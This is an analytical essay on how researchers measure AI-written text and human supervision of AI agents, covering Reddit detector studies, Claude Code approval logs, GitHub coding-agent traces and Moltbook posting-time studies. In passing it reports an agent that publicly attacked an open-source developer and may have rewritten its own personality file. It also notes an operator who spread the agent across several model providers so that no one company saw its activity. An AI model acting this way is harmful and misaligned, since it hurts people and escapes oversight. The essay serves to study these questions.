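*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no visible increase in AI-generated text. Posts and comments from 2024–25 had almost the same Fast-DetectGPT scores as those from 2021–22. But the study's tests showed that the detector could not reliably recognise AI-generated comments, so the similar scores are weak evidence that people wrote the 2024–25 posts and comments.

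La Cava and colleagues also count users, not only comments. They report that the average share of users who adopted AI text peaked at about 2%, and that AI text made up between 10% and 40% of these users' comments. They say this 2% of active users produced all of the AI text. That would be true by definition if a single flagged comment is enough to count someone as an AI user, and their figures are consistent with such a rule. They removed people with only one post to reduce noise.

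Under a one-comment rule, false alarms alone could produce similar numbers. Suppose that nobody uses AI, each person writes five long comments, and the detector wrongly flags 0.4% of comments. The share of people with at least one flagged comment is then:

1 − 0.996⁵ = 2%

Almost all of them would have exactly one flagged comment out of five, so AI would seem to have written 20% of their comments. False alarms are unlikely to explain the Reddit figures entirely, because the figures rose when ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues conclude that people who adopt AI tools tend to rely on them for a significant share of what they post, but a person with few long comments can reach 20% with a single flag.

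The rule also makes the count depend on how much people post. Suppose two people each use AI for 20% of their long comments, and the detector catches half of those AI comments with no false alarms. If one person writes two long comments and the other writes twenty, the first has a 19% chance of being counted as an AI user and the second has an 88% chance.

Research on scientists has the same problem. Contaldi describes a study in which Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists who adopt language models post between 24% and 89% more preprints. The study dated each scientist's adoption from the first month in which one of their abstracts crossed a detection threshold. Critics replied that at least one abstract is more likely to cross the threshold in a month when a scientist submits many papers. If each abstract has a 2% chance of crossing it by mistake, a month with one paper has a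 2% chance of being wrongly marked as the start of AI use, and a month with four papers has nearly an 8% chance. The critics found that the same method produced an apparent increase in output even with placebo adoption dates.

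## How are agents counted when a person supervises them?

A text classifier can at best estimate who wrote a post. When a human-supervised agent wrote it, a count may also depend on who decided to publish it, and the text rarely shows that. The best evidence about supervision comes from coding agents, which write and change software. Their makers keep logs of what users approve, and the agents leave public traces on GitHub.

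### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table adds what an outsider might see.

| User's role | What the user does | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
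| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Ordinary human activity, perhaps with AI-written passages |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Work by both, if each part carries a signature |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent works | The agent's work, and any feedback given in public |
| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs permission | The agent's work |
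| Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent's work |

MJ Rathbun's operator was not an operator in this narrower sense.

An outsider can't tell an approver from an observer by reading a post, because the text doesn't show whether a person approved it. A consultant is also indistinguishable unless the feedback is public, as when a developer comments on an agent's proposal on GitHub. Operators and collaborators are easier to notice, but only if somebody has labelled which parts came from the person and which from the agent.

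The levels also describe how developers designed an agent, which may differ from how people use it. MJ Rathbun's operator could send it messages and change its instructions, so the agent did not meet the definition of the observer level. But the operator said they mostly watched.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by experiment. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks without help. If it fails, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, and logs the help given. The agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds. This measures how much help an agent needs, but a study of real accounts has to establish how much supervision took place, and researchers would need similar logs from ordinary use to do that.

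### What usage logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs of this kind from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it stops. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

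A study would find that supervision falls with experience if it counted only step-by-step approval, but that it rises if it counted interruptions. The result also depends on whether the study counts turns or sessions. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of containing at least one at the lower interruption rate and a 61% chance at the higher rate. Most longer sessions would then include some human intervention, even though users interrupt fewer than one turn in ten.

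Counting interruptions also leaves out part of what people contribute. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. A user who never interrupts may still make the main decisions by answering such questions.

The rise in auto-approval may reflect heavy users who preferred it from the beginning, rather than individuals changing their habits. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would help separate the two explanations. Some users may also have simply changed a default setting they disliked.

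Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build with its models. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and had Claude judge whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73% of the calls overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. But the true figure could be higher than 73% if customers' staff review the agent's work later in their own software, which Anthropic cannot see. Counting tool calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them, just as counting posts gives more weight to accounts that post often, like Sobieski's.

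All these figures come from one company describing its own products, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test the result. They may supervise an agent quite differently when it writes social media posts.

### Does approval make an action the person's?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone does not establish this, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

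More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

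Anthropic uses this comparison to argue for "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most permission prompts. The testers also had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison, an independent developer, still accepts the main point, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real", but adds that the automated check would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

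There is a good case for holding the person responsible anyway, because they chose the task, started the agent and could have refused. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites Treude's finding that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code.

However, a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A manager who signs a letter without reading it is responsible for it but didn't choose its wording. Similarly, a user who would have approved almost any command hasn't really chosen the one that appeared. Feng and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping".

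People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer might correct a plan and then approve fifty commands automatically. Recording fifty human decisions would overstate the developer's involvement, but the correction would be lost if the study recorded none. A prevalence study would be more informative if it recorded separately whether a person could have stopped an action and whether they changed anything.

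Software changes can also disrupt such a measure. New sessions on several Claude plans began running in auto mode by default on August 14, 2026. Human approvals probably fell sharply after that date, even if users were paying as much attention as before.

### Supervision that outsiders cannot check

MJ Rathbun had its own GitHub account and blog, so outsiders could more easily tell that it was an agent than how a person supervised it. Before the operator came forward, they could see that the account identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, that it acted through GitHub's command-line tool, and that it had stayed active for 59 hours. Shambaugh had concluded that an autonomous agent whose owner was unknown attacked him. But any private instructions the operator sent during those hours would have left no public trace.

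According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and rotated between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything it did. Even a study using one company's logs would therefore have covered only part of the agent's activity. The operator says their only response to reports of negative feedback was to tell the agent to "act more professional".

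The operator also published SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh could not determine who wrote which lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, others read like AI writing, and the default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator says they don't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared, so the agent may have added them and partly configured itself.

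The agent's blog had a nearly matching copy of the file, without the last several lines. The match is weak confirmation, because the operator could post to the same blog. The Shamblog notes that outsiders have no record of the agent's activity beyond its actions on GitHub. The article in The Decoder relies on the operator's statement and Shambaugh's analysis, so it isn't independent evidence either.

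Even in a single case, the answer depends on what is being estimated. Shambaugh's odds add up to a 95% chance that an agent was running at all, but only a 75% chance that it acted without direction. The possibility that a person is posing as an agent also makes it hard to count agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, disclosed in April 2025, involved more human review. The researchers used several accounts to post AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. They did not tell the forum's members. They later said they had written none of the comments themselves but had reviewed each one before posting to make sure it was not harmful. The comments that passed this review included some written as if by a rape victim.

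The researchers say a person approved every comment, while MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to have seen the attack before it appeared. A count of AI-written text would include both cases, but a count of agents that publish without human approval would include only MJ Rathbun, if both statements about the supervisors' own conduct are true.

### The traces that coding agents leave

On GitHub, agents often work through the accounts of the people who use them. Researchers therefore look for traces in a project's files and history. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request proposes adding one or more commits to a project. Agents may reveal themselves in several places:

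- A commit can name an agent as author or co-author.
- A branch, which holds work separately from the main version of the code, can have a name that begins with the agent's, such as "codex/".
- A pull request can carry a label with the agent's name.
- A project can contain files that configure an agent or give it instructions, such as CLAUDE.md.
- The account that opened a pull request can belong to an agent.

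Different agents leave different traces. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub for these traces in October 2025. The table gives the approximate number of matches for the most common pattern of each kind.

| Agent | Author or co-author lines | Branch names | Labels | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.7 million | 20,700 | – | 141,000 |
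| Codex | 305 | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 3,300 |
| Copilot | 190,000 | 338,000 | – | 45,300 |
| Cursor | 206,000 | 209,000 | – | 98,300 |

A study that searched only for co-author lines would find thousands of times as many traces of Claude Code as of Codex. A study that searched only for branch names would find about a hundred times as many traces of Codex as of Claude Code. Either result would mostly reflect how the two companies set up their products.

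*Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same team, combined 196 such rules covering 63 agents. The team checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. After resolving disagreements, they found eight clear false positives among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files, along with some borderline cases. A trace is therefore strong evidence that somebody used an agent. However, the samples came only from projects with traces in both files and commits, so the rules may be less reliable for projects with traces in only one of the two.

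The check also does not measure sensitivity, which is a greater problem. Users can switch off co-author lines, keep an agent's configuration files out of the project, or copy its code into a commit of their own. Robbes and colleagues count any commit without a visible trace of an agent as human, unless it comes from a known conventional bot, so their "human" commits can include code written by agents.

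The labeling can also overstate AI involvement. When a pull request has an agent's trace, the team labels every commit by its author as AI-assisted, including any that a person wrote by hand. GitHub can combine a whole pull request into a single commit, which then counts as AI-assisted even if an agent wrote only part of it.

### What the range of 22% to 29% means

Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 21, 2026. The two figures come from different assumptions about hidden use, so the range is not a confidence interval.

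The lower figure counts projects with a visible trace. The team found 15,467 projects with traces in their files, including 2,606 whose only file trace was in .gitignore, a list of files to keep out of the shared project. Another 12,951 projects had no file traces but showed an agent in their commits or pull requests. Together these make:

15,467 + 12,951 = 28,418 projects, or 22.20%

The higher figure adds an estimate of projects with no traces at all. Of the 15,467 projects with file traces, only 61.03% also had commit traces. If commit traces reveal the same share of adopters among the other projects, the 12,951 found there represent a larger number:

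15,467 + 12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 36,687 projects, or 28.66%

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with perfect specificity. It uses 61.03% as the sensitivity of commit traces, calibrated on projects with file traces. The correction works only if commit traces have the same sensitivity in projects without file traces.

Published counts suggest that commit traces may be less common in projects that keep agent files out of view. Of the projects with visible agent files, 64.5% also had commit traces, compared with about 44% of the 2,606 projects that mentioned such files only in .gitignore. People who hide an agent's files may also be more likely to remove its name from their commits. If the 44% figure applied to all projects without file traces, total adoption would be about 35%, well above the published range.

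Another possible explanation for the difference is that some developers who never used a coding agent copied a standard .gitignore file that mentions them. That would lower the 44% figure and mean that some of the 15,467 projects are not adopters. Robbes and colleagues call their higher estimate a very rough approximation but still expect the true value to lie within the range. The evidence does not rule out a value above it.

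The choice of projects also affects the result. The study included only projects with at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and excluded copies of other projects. Its list dates from August 2025, so it omits projects created between then and February 2026. Newer projects use agents more often, with file traces in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. The estimate therefore probably understates adoption among all projects active in February.

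"Adoption" is also a poor measure of how much work the agents did, because a project counts as an adopter after a single trace. Among 12,027 projects with file traces and at least ten later commits, 73% had at least one AI-assisted commit. In about 42% of the projects, at least 5% of commits were AI-assisted, and in 18%, more than 20% were. These shares would probably be higher if the researchers could see every use of an agent.

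### Whose account opened the pull request?

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) divides pull requests into three groups. The data combine AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests linked to five coding agents, with other pull requests from the same projects. The totals below are sums of the paper's published counts.

| Group | Rule | Closed pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
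| AI-only | In AIDev, from an account classified as a bot | 8,596 | 55% |
| Human plus AI | In AIDev, from any other account | 23,765 | 81% |
| Human-only | Not in AIDev, from an account not classified as a bot | 169,250 | 83% |

The classification depends on whose account opened the pull request, although the group names suggest a division of labour. If a developer asks Codex for a complete change and submits it unread from their own account, the pull request counts as human plus AI. A pull request opened by a bot account counts as AI-only, even if a developer then rewrites half of it.

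The acceptance rates are poor evidence that human involvement improves an agent's work. People who run an agent on their own computer can discard its failures before anyone else sees them, while an agent that opens pull requests from its own account may fail in public. The groups may also contain different agents and different kinds of task.

MJ Rathbun could have ended up in the third group. OpenClaw is not one of the five agents in AIDev, and the account's name, crabby-rathbun, does not end in "bot". Gao and colleagues also use a program that identifies bots by their comment patterns, but they warn that it may miss bots in projects with little activity. Unless the program identified the account as a bot, their rules would classify the agent's pull request as human-only.

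### Who finished the work?

Commits can show whether people changed an agent's work after it opened a pull request, if the agent signs its own commits. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. They report that in 78.9% of these, one person both reviewed the work and committed code to it. They conclude that most collaboration between people and agents depends on a single developer.

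That figure probably overstates how much code people wrote. Raida and Hou treat a commit as human if it contains no identifier linked to an agent or automated account. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2% carry any mark identifying the agent. A developer who asked Codex for a change and accepted the result without editing it could therefore appear to have written the code by hand.

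Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoid this error by leaving Codex out of their analysis of commits. They studied 6,774 accepted pull requests that five agents had made to popular projects. In the 3,940 that did not come from Codex, agents wrote an average of 78.8% of the commits in each pull request, and 54.1% of the pull requests contained only agent commits. The other 45.9% had at least one commit without an agent's mark, which may mean that a person worked on the code or that the agent left no mark.

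Excluding Codex prevents misclassification but leaves out 42% of the pull requests, so the reported 54.1% applies only to agents that usually mark their commits. Across all 6,774 pull requests, the share written entirely by agents could range from 31%, if every Codex pull request contained some human code, to 73%, if none did. The upper figure would be higher if some unmarked commits by the other agents were also AI-written.

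The team also searched for later pull requests that corrected accepted agent code within 30 days, and confirmed the matches with human annotators and a language model. About 4.5% of accepted agent pull requests needed such a fix. The agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the 263 confirmed fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. These shares varied by agent, with Copilot opening 95% of the fixes to its own work and people opening 38% of the fixes to Codex's.

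Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude from this that agents "largely finish their own job". The result supports a narrower claim about which accounts and tools produced the fixes. A pull request would still count as the agent fixing its own work if a person had noticed the bug, worked out the cause and asked the same agent to correct it. The researchers acknowledge that they counted who committed or marked a change, which may differ from who wrote it.

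Results can differ when researchers follow the code for longer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Sawada and colleagues, who tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that people wrote 83.2% of all commits. Fixes within a month are a small part of software maintenance, so agents could write most of those fixes while people make most of the later changes. A project's AI share would then depend on whether researchers measured it when an agent submitted the code or after people had worked on it for a year.

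## Can posting times show whether a person or an agent was acting on Moltbook?

Posting times can show that software published an account's posts, but they cannot reliably show whether a person told the software what to post or when. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to infer this for Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents. It estimated that 15.3% of regular posters there were autonomous and that people influenced 54.8%. Both estimates assume that an agent left alone posts at steady intervals, but such an agent can easily post irregularly, and an agent can also post steadily while its owner often steps in.

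### People behind the agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic communities. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun. Within days, its accounts were debating their own consciousness, preaching a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

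People could shape these posts without writing them. Besides a personality file like MJ Rathbun's, owners can write files that set an agent's posting rules and what it remembers between sessions (10a Labs, 2026, *When Agents Talk*). Moltbook's operators also influence agents through a checklist that each agent regularly downloads from the site and follows (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). An owner can also tell an agent at any time to post about a particular subject.

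A person could also post without an agent. 10a Labs notes that people can pass Moltbook's test for automated users by hand or with a language model, then post through the site's programming interface. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. Li cites reporting by 404 Media that a security flaw in the site's first days let people post as any agent they chose.

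The number of agents is a poor guide to how many people were involved. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or about 88 agents per owner. Most of those agents probably never posted. Li's data from the first fourteen days contain 55,932 active agents and 18,651 owners, or about three agents per owner if the owner records cover all of these agents.

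Some owners ran far more than three agents. Among the first 22,020 agents in the data, 31% belonged to groups of at least three with nearly identical names, including 167 variants of "coalition_node". One person's decision could therefore appear as the behaviour of more than a hundred accounts.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, known as its heartbeat. According to Li, agents on Moltbook woke every four hours or more, read the forum, decided whether to post, and went dormant again. A prompt from a person can arrive at any time and would interrupt this rhythm. To measure the interruption, Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation:

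**coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap**

Four gaps of four hours each give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.2.

The calculation uses only posts, not comments, because an agent can reply to a mention immediately. It also excludes gaps of less than a second between posts, which probably come from duplicate submissions. Only 9,838 accounts had the required five posts.

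| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous (very regular) | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous (regular) | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced (irregular) | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced (very irregular) | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Chu and colleagues had also treated regular timing as evidence of automation on Twitter, but they wanted to know whether a program was posting at all. On Moltbook a program nearly always does the posting, and Li wants to know whether a person prompted it, which is harder to tell from timestamps.

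### Irregular agents that nobody prompted

An agent that wakes every four hours doesn't have to post every four hours. Suppose it posts on a random fraction p of its wake-ups. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then averages 1/p, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives:

**coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)**

An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a coefficient of variation of 0.71 for the time between posts. If it posts on fewer than 75% of its wake-ups, the coefficient is above 0.5 and the agent is not classified as autonomous, even though no person has intervened.

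Over a long record, random skipping cannot push the coefficient above 1, so it explains mixed accounts better than human-influenced ones. Other ordinary events can push it higher. For example, OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and some owners switch their machines off. If an agent posts every 30 minutes but its computer is off for eight hours each night, its coefficient is about 1.8, even though the owner prompted none of the posts.

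The schedule may also have varied. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a default heartbeat of 30 minutes, not four hours, and found six changes to Moltbook's instructions in the 40 days they studied. If an agent posted at every wake-up, on a four-hour schedule one week and a 30-minute schedule the next, its coefficient of variation for the two weeks would be 1.24, even though its posts were evenly spaced within each week.

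Missing data have the same effect as skipped posts. If a researcher's software randomly records only half the posts from a perfectly regular agent, the formula again gives 0.71. Li's dataset is probably missing many posts, although Li describes the collection as complete. It has 226,938 posts in total and runs to 10 February, while Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted 371,221 on 9 February alone. The effect on the classification depends on whether the collection missed whole accounts or some of the posts from each.

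### Regular accounts with a person behind them

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for five days, and its owner prompts an extra post an hour after 15 of the scheduled ones. A third of the account's posts come directly from human prompts, but its coefficient is only 0.47, so it still counts as autonomous.

A person can also write every post and have a scheduler publish them at fixed intervals, much as Sobieski did on Twitter. Li acknowledges that owners could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts. Li argues that this would take sustained effort, but a timer can automate it.

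Some of the steadiest accounts may have been running simple scripts. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts in Moltbook's first two months were short commands for creating or claiming cryptocurrency tokens, mostly in a fixed format that separate software reads. A program that repeats one of these commands every hour would have a coefficient near 0. Li found a high autonomous share, 64%, in one group of posts about "CLAW Mint", and CLAW was among the most common tokens in Ayan's data.

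The posting rate also fits poorly with a four-hour heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time makes six posts a day, but Li reports a median of 11.3 for the autonomous class. At least half of these accounts therefore woke more often, posted more than once per wake-up, or did not use the heartbeat to post.

Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the early data, typically commenting on the same post within 12 seconds of each other. Li concludes that one person controlled all four through a script. That is plausible, but it means Li treats machine-like timing as evidence of human control in comments and of autonomy in posts. Timing can show that either was automated, but a person could still have planned every detail.

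### How short records change the result

Five posts give only four gaps, which is too few to measure a rhythm. An account that posts at completely random times has a coefficient of 1 over a long record. With only five posts, it has a 13% chance of falling below 0.5 and counting as autonomous, or 20% if the researcher uses the other common formula for the standard deviation. These chances are close to the 15.3% that Li reports. They fall quickly as the number of posts rises, so the published total would be easier to interpret alongside separate results for accounts with five, ten and fifty posts.

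The length of the study also affects the classification. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, accounts that had looked regular began to show longer gaps, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. New accounts raised the share by 4.6 points, so the total barely changed. Observing an account for longer doesn't change how involved its owner is, so part of the classification reflects how long each account was observed.

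Li also calculated the autonomous share in separate windows of about three days. It was 9.2% just before a shutdown of the site, 47.9% just after, and 39.3% a few days later. Some of this variation could be real, since owners may have prompted their agents constantly in the excitement of the launch. But two of the three figures are more than twice the main estimate of 15.3%, so that estimate could not describe a stable feature of the site even if the method worked perfectly.

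### The shutdown as a test

In early February, Moltbook went offline after the security flaw became public. It returned on 3 February, having reset agents' login credentials. Li treats this as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects two groups differently, and uses it as the main validation of the method. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

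This interpretation is plausible because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and an owner who prompts an agent several times a day would notice the outage sooner than one who left it running. But the shutdown itself creates a problem for the test.

Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 30 normal gaps and one gap caused by the shutdown, would have an average gap of 5.3 hours and a standard deviation of about 7.1 hours. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.3, so it would be classified as "human-influenced" only because the website was down.

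More posts would not fix this within the fortnight. With n four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, the coefficient is:

10√n / (n + 11)

This is above 1 for every n from 2 to 76. Fourteen days, minus the shutdown, can hold at most 73 four-hour gaps. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the shutdown would therefore count as human-influenced, as long as it posted both before and after the shutdown and had enough posts to classify. Its value would fall below 0.5 only after about 378 four-hour gaps, or 63 days of posting.

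This assumes that Li left the shutdown gap in the calculation. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second and mentions no adjustment for the shutdown. The analysis code is public, so another researcher could remove the gap and count how many accounts change class. The gap can't explain the 9.2% figure, which comes from before the restart.

If the shutdown gap was left in the data, it would also undermine the validation. An account that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, while an account that joined later has no such gap. Early returners would look more irregular than other accounts even if timing revealed nothing about human involvement.

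This could also explain a contradiction in the results. Li says that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people re-engaged because they needed no manual reconfiguration, and cites the 47.9% autonomous share from 3 to 6 February. But the credential reset applied to all agents, and Li says elsewhere that regular agents had to wait for their owners to reconnect them. These two accounts of who returned first can't both be right, but both percentages could be, because a window that starts after the restart leaves out the shutdown gap. The same agent could count as human-influenced over the fortnight and autonomous within the window.

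Other details of the test are inconsistent. The 36.9% baseline differs from the 54.8% of accounts that the study classifies as human-influenced, and may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44. A start one day later, on 1 February, would give 44 hours and match a date in the introduction. Li says the work took under three weeks from data collection to manuscript, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

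### Content, owners and viral posts

If the timing of posts reflected human influence, other evidence of that influence should agree with it. Li compared the timing with features of the text, including promotional language, phrases that report a completed task, and exaggerated talk of being an AI. Li also compared it with data from the owners' Twitter accounts, including their follower counts. Neither the content (P = 0.20) nor the owner data (P = 0.42) was significantly associated with timing.

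Li interprets this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of an agent's behaviour. That could be true, since an owner might write an advertisement into an agent's configuration and then leave the agent to post on schedule. But Li introduced these checks because they should correlate with human influence, so their failure to do so isn't evidence for the method. The shutdown remains its main support.

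The study's best-known conclusion is that people were behind Moltbook's viral stories. Li traced six themes, such as machine consciousness and Crustafarianism, to the first account that mentioned each, and found that none was clearly autonomous. Only four of the six accounts had a usable timing classification, with three irregular and one mixed. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones:

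(1 − 0.153)⁴ = 0.51

The result therefore had about a 50% chance of occurring. An account's overall pattern of posting times also can't show whether a person prompted a particular post.

Li also found that most of these themes became rarer after the restart. Hostility to humans, for example, fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. People may have been promoting the theme and then stopped, but the drop could also reflect a change in which agents came back, or a passing fashion. References to "my human" also fell by almost three quarters, and Li attributes that theme to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions.

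### Can any timing evidence settle the question?

Lewis (2026) criticises the method in *Autoreflection*. She argues that regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person, since an agent may choose not to post. Lewis instead uses timestamps precise to a fraction of a second to find accounts whose activity is too machine-like to be a person typing. This use of timing is sounder because it relies on activity that people can't produce. However, it only identifies who sent the posts, and a person could still have told the agent what to say.

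Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents and took it as a sign of automation, which is nearly the opposite of Li's interpretation. No independent team appears to have tested either interpretation on agents whose prompts it had recorded.

Posting times may be of limited use for showing whether an agent acted on its own. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that any post an agent makes on its own could also result from private instructions, because an owner can specify the topic, style and approximate time. However, if an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted without one. That speed can rule out a prompt written after the event, but the owner may still have told the agent the day before to comment on any news about a certain company.

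*Behind the Prompt* also acknowledges that groups of accounts may differ on average even when nobody can classify an individual account. A timing study could still help compare groups, provided that the groups do not also differ in their schedules, outages or numbers of posts.

### Studies that leave accounts unclassified

Several teams avoid the problem by making claims that do not depend on who controlled each account. Ayan says that the data cannot show whether an agent acts autonomously, is directed by a person or is operated by one. Ayan instead sorts posts into token commands and ordinary language, a distinction anyone can check by reading the posts.

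10a Labs classified 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and noted that this result doesn't depend on how many accounts are autonomous. An instruction that tricks an agent into revealing a password is just as dangerous whether a person or another agent wrote it.

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, classified 1.0% of posts as political propaganda and found that 1.5% of agents had produced all of it. They advise treating their findings as patterns on Moltbook rather than clean evidence about autonomous agents, partly because one person may control several accounts. The share of posts classified as propaganda doesn't depend on who wrote them, but the share of agents is a count of accounts, so the number of people responsible could be much smaller.

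In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for posts that present AI agents as a group with shared interests, and found that two of 227 accounts had written 44% of them. They treat very high posting volume as evidence of automation but do not label any account a bot, and they note that one system may run several personas. If the two accounts share an owner, one person's configuration could be behind nearly half of the posts that seem to express a collective identity.

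By contrast, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, accept the agents-only rule and present their results as describing how autonomous agents communicate. Their counts of topics and emotions may be accurate, but they cannot show what agents discuss without people because they include any posts that people prompted or wrote.

### What owners say they do

Asking owners can reveal human influence that posting times miss. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents in July and August 2026 and surveyed 53.

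Some owners interviewed shaped their agent's interests more than its individual posts. One talked with his agent at length about culture, ideas and books that had influenced him, and said, "I gave my agent a library card." Another had set his agent to discuss affordable food, and widened its subject to finance when he noticed its replies becoming repetitive. A third said he would rather change his agent's starting material than correct single posts. Involvement varied, and one owner hardly cared what his agent said as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam.

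In the survey, 50 of the 53 owners had changed their agent's setup during the period they were asked about, usually the agent's last 30 days of activity. About two thirds had made changes at least weekly. These changes can affect everything the agent writes afterwards without affecting when it posts. If an owner rewrites an agent's personality file every Sunday and the agent posts every four hours, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts stays at 0.

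The owners who answered the survey are probably more involved than most. Lai and colleagues considered only agents that had been active for at least 15 days without repeated long breaks, which left 30,076 of 181,585. They then limited the survey to agents whose posts differed from those of other agents and whose owners they could identify. They contacted 285 people, and 53 gave valid answers. Those 53 are unlikely to include anyone who set up an agent in January and forgot about it. Many owners may have done so, since 75.4% of the accounts that first looked autonomous in Li's data posted nothing in the final days of the study.

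The survey therefore cannot estimate how many owners guide their agents. But it shows that an owner can often guide an agent that also keeps posting automatically, and a timing measure is most likely to miss this combination.

### What the 15.3% measures

Among accounts with at least five recorded posts, 15.3% had gaps between posts that varied by less than half their average length. These 1,510 accounts were 2.7% of the active agents in the data, and the method could not classify the 82% that posted fewer than five times. The true number of autonomous agents could be lower, because scripts and scheduled human posts can also be regular, or higher, because an unprompted agent can skip posts, change schedule or lose its connection.

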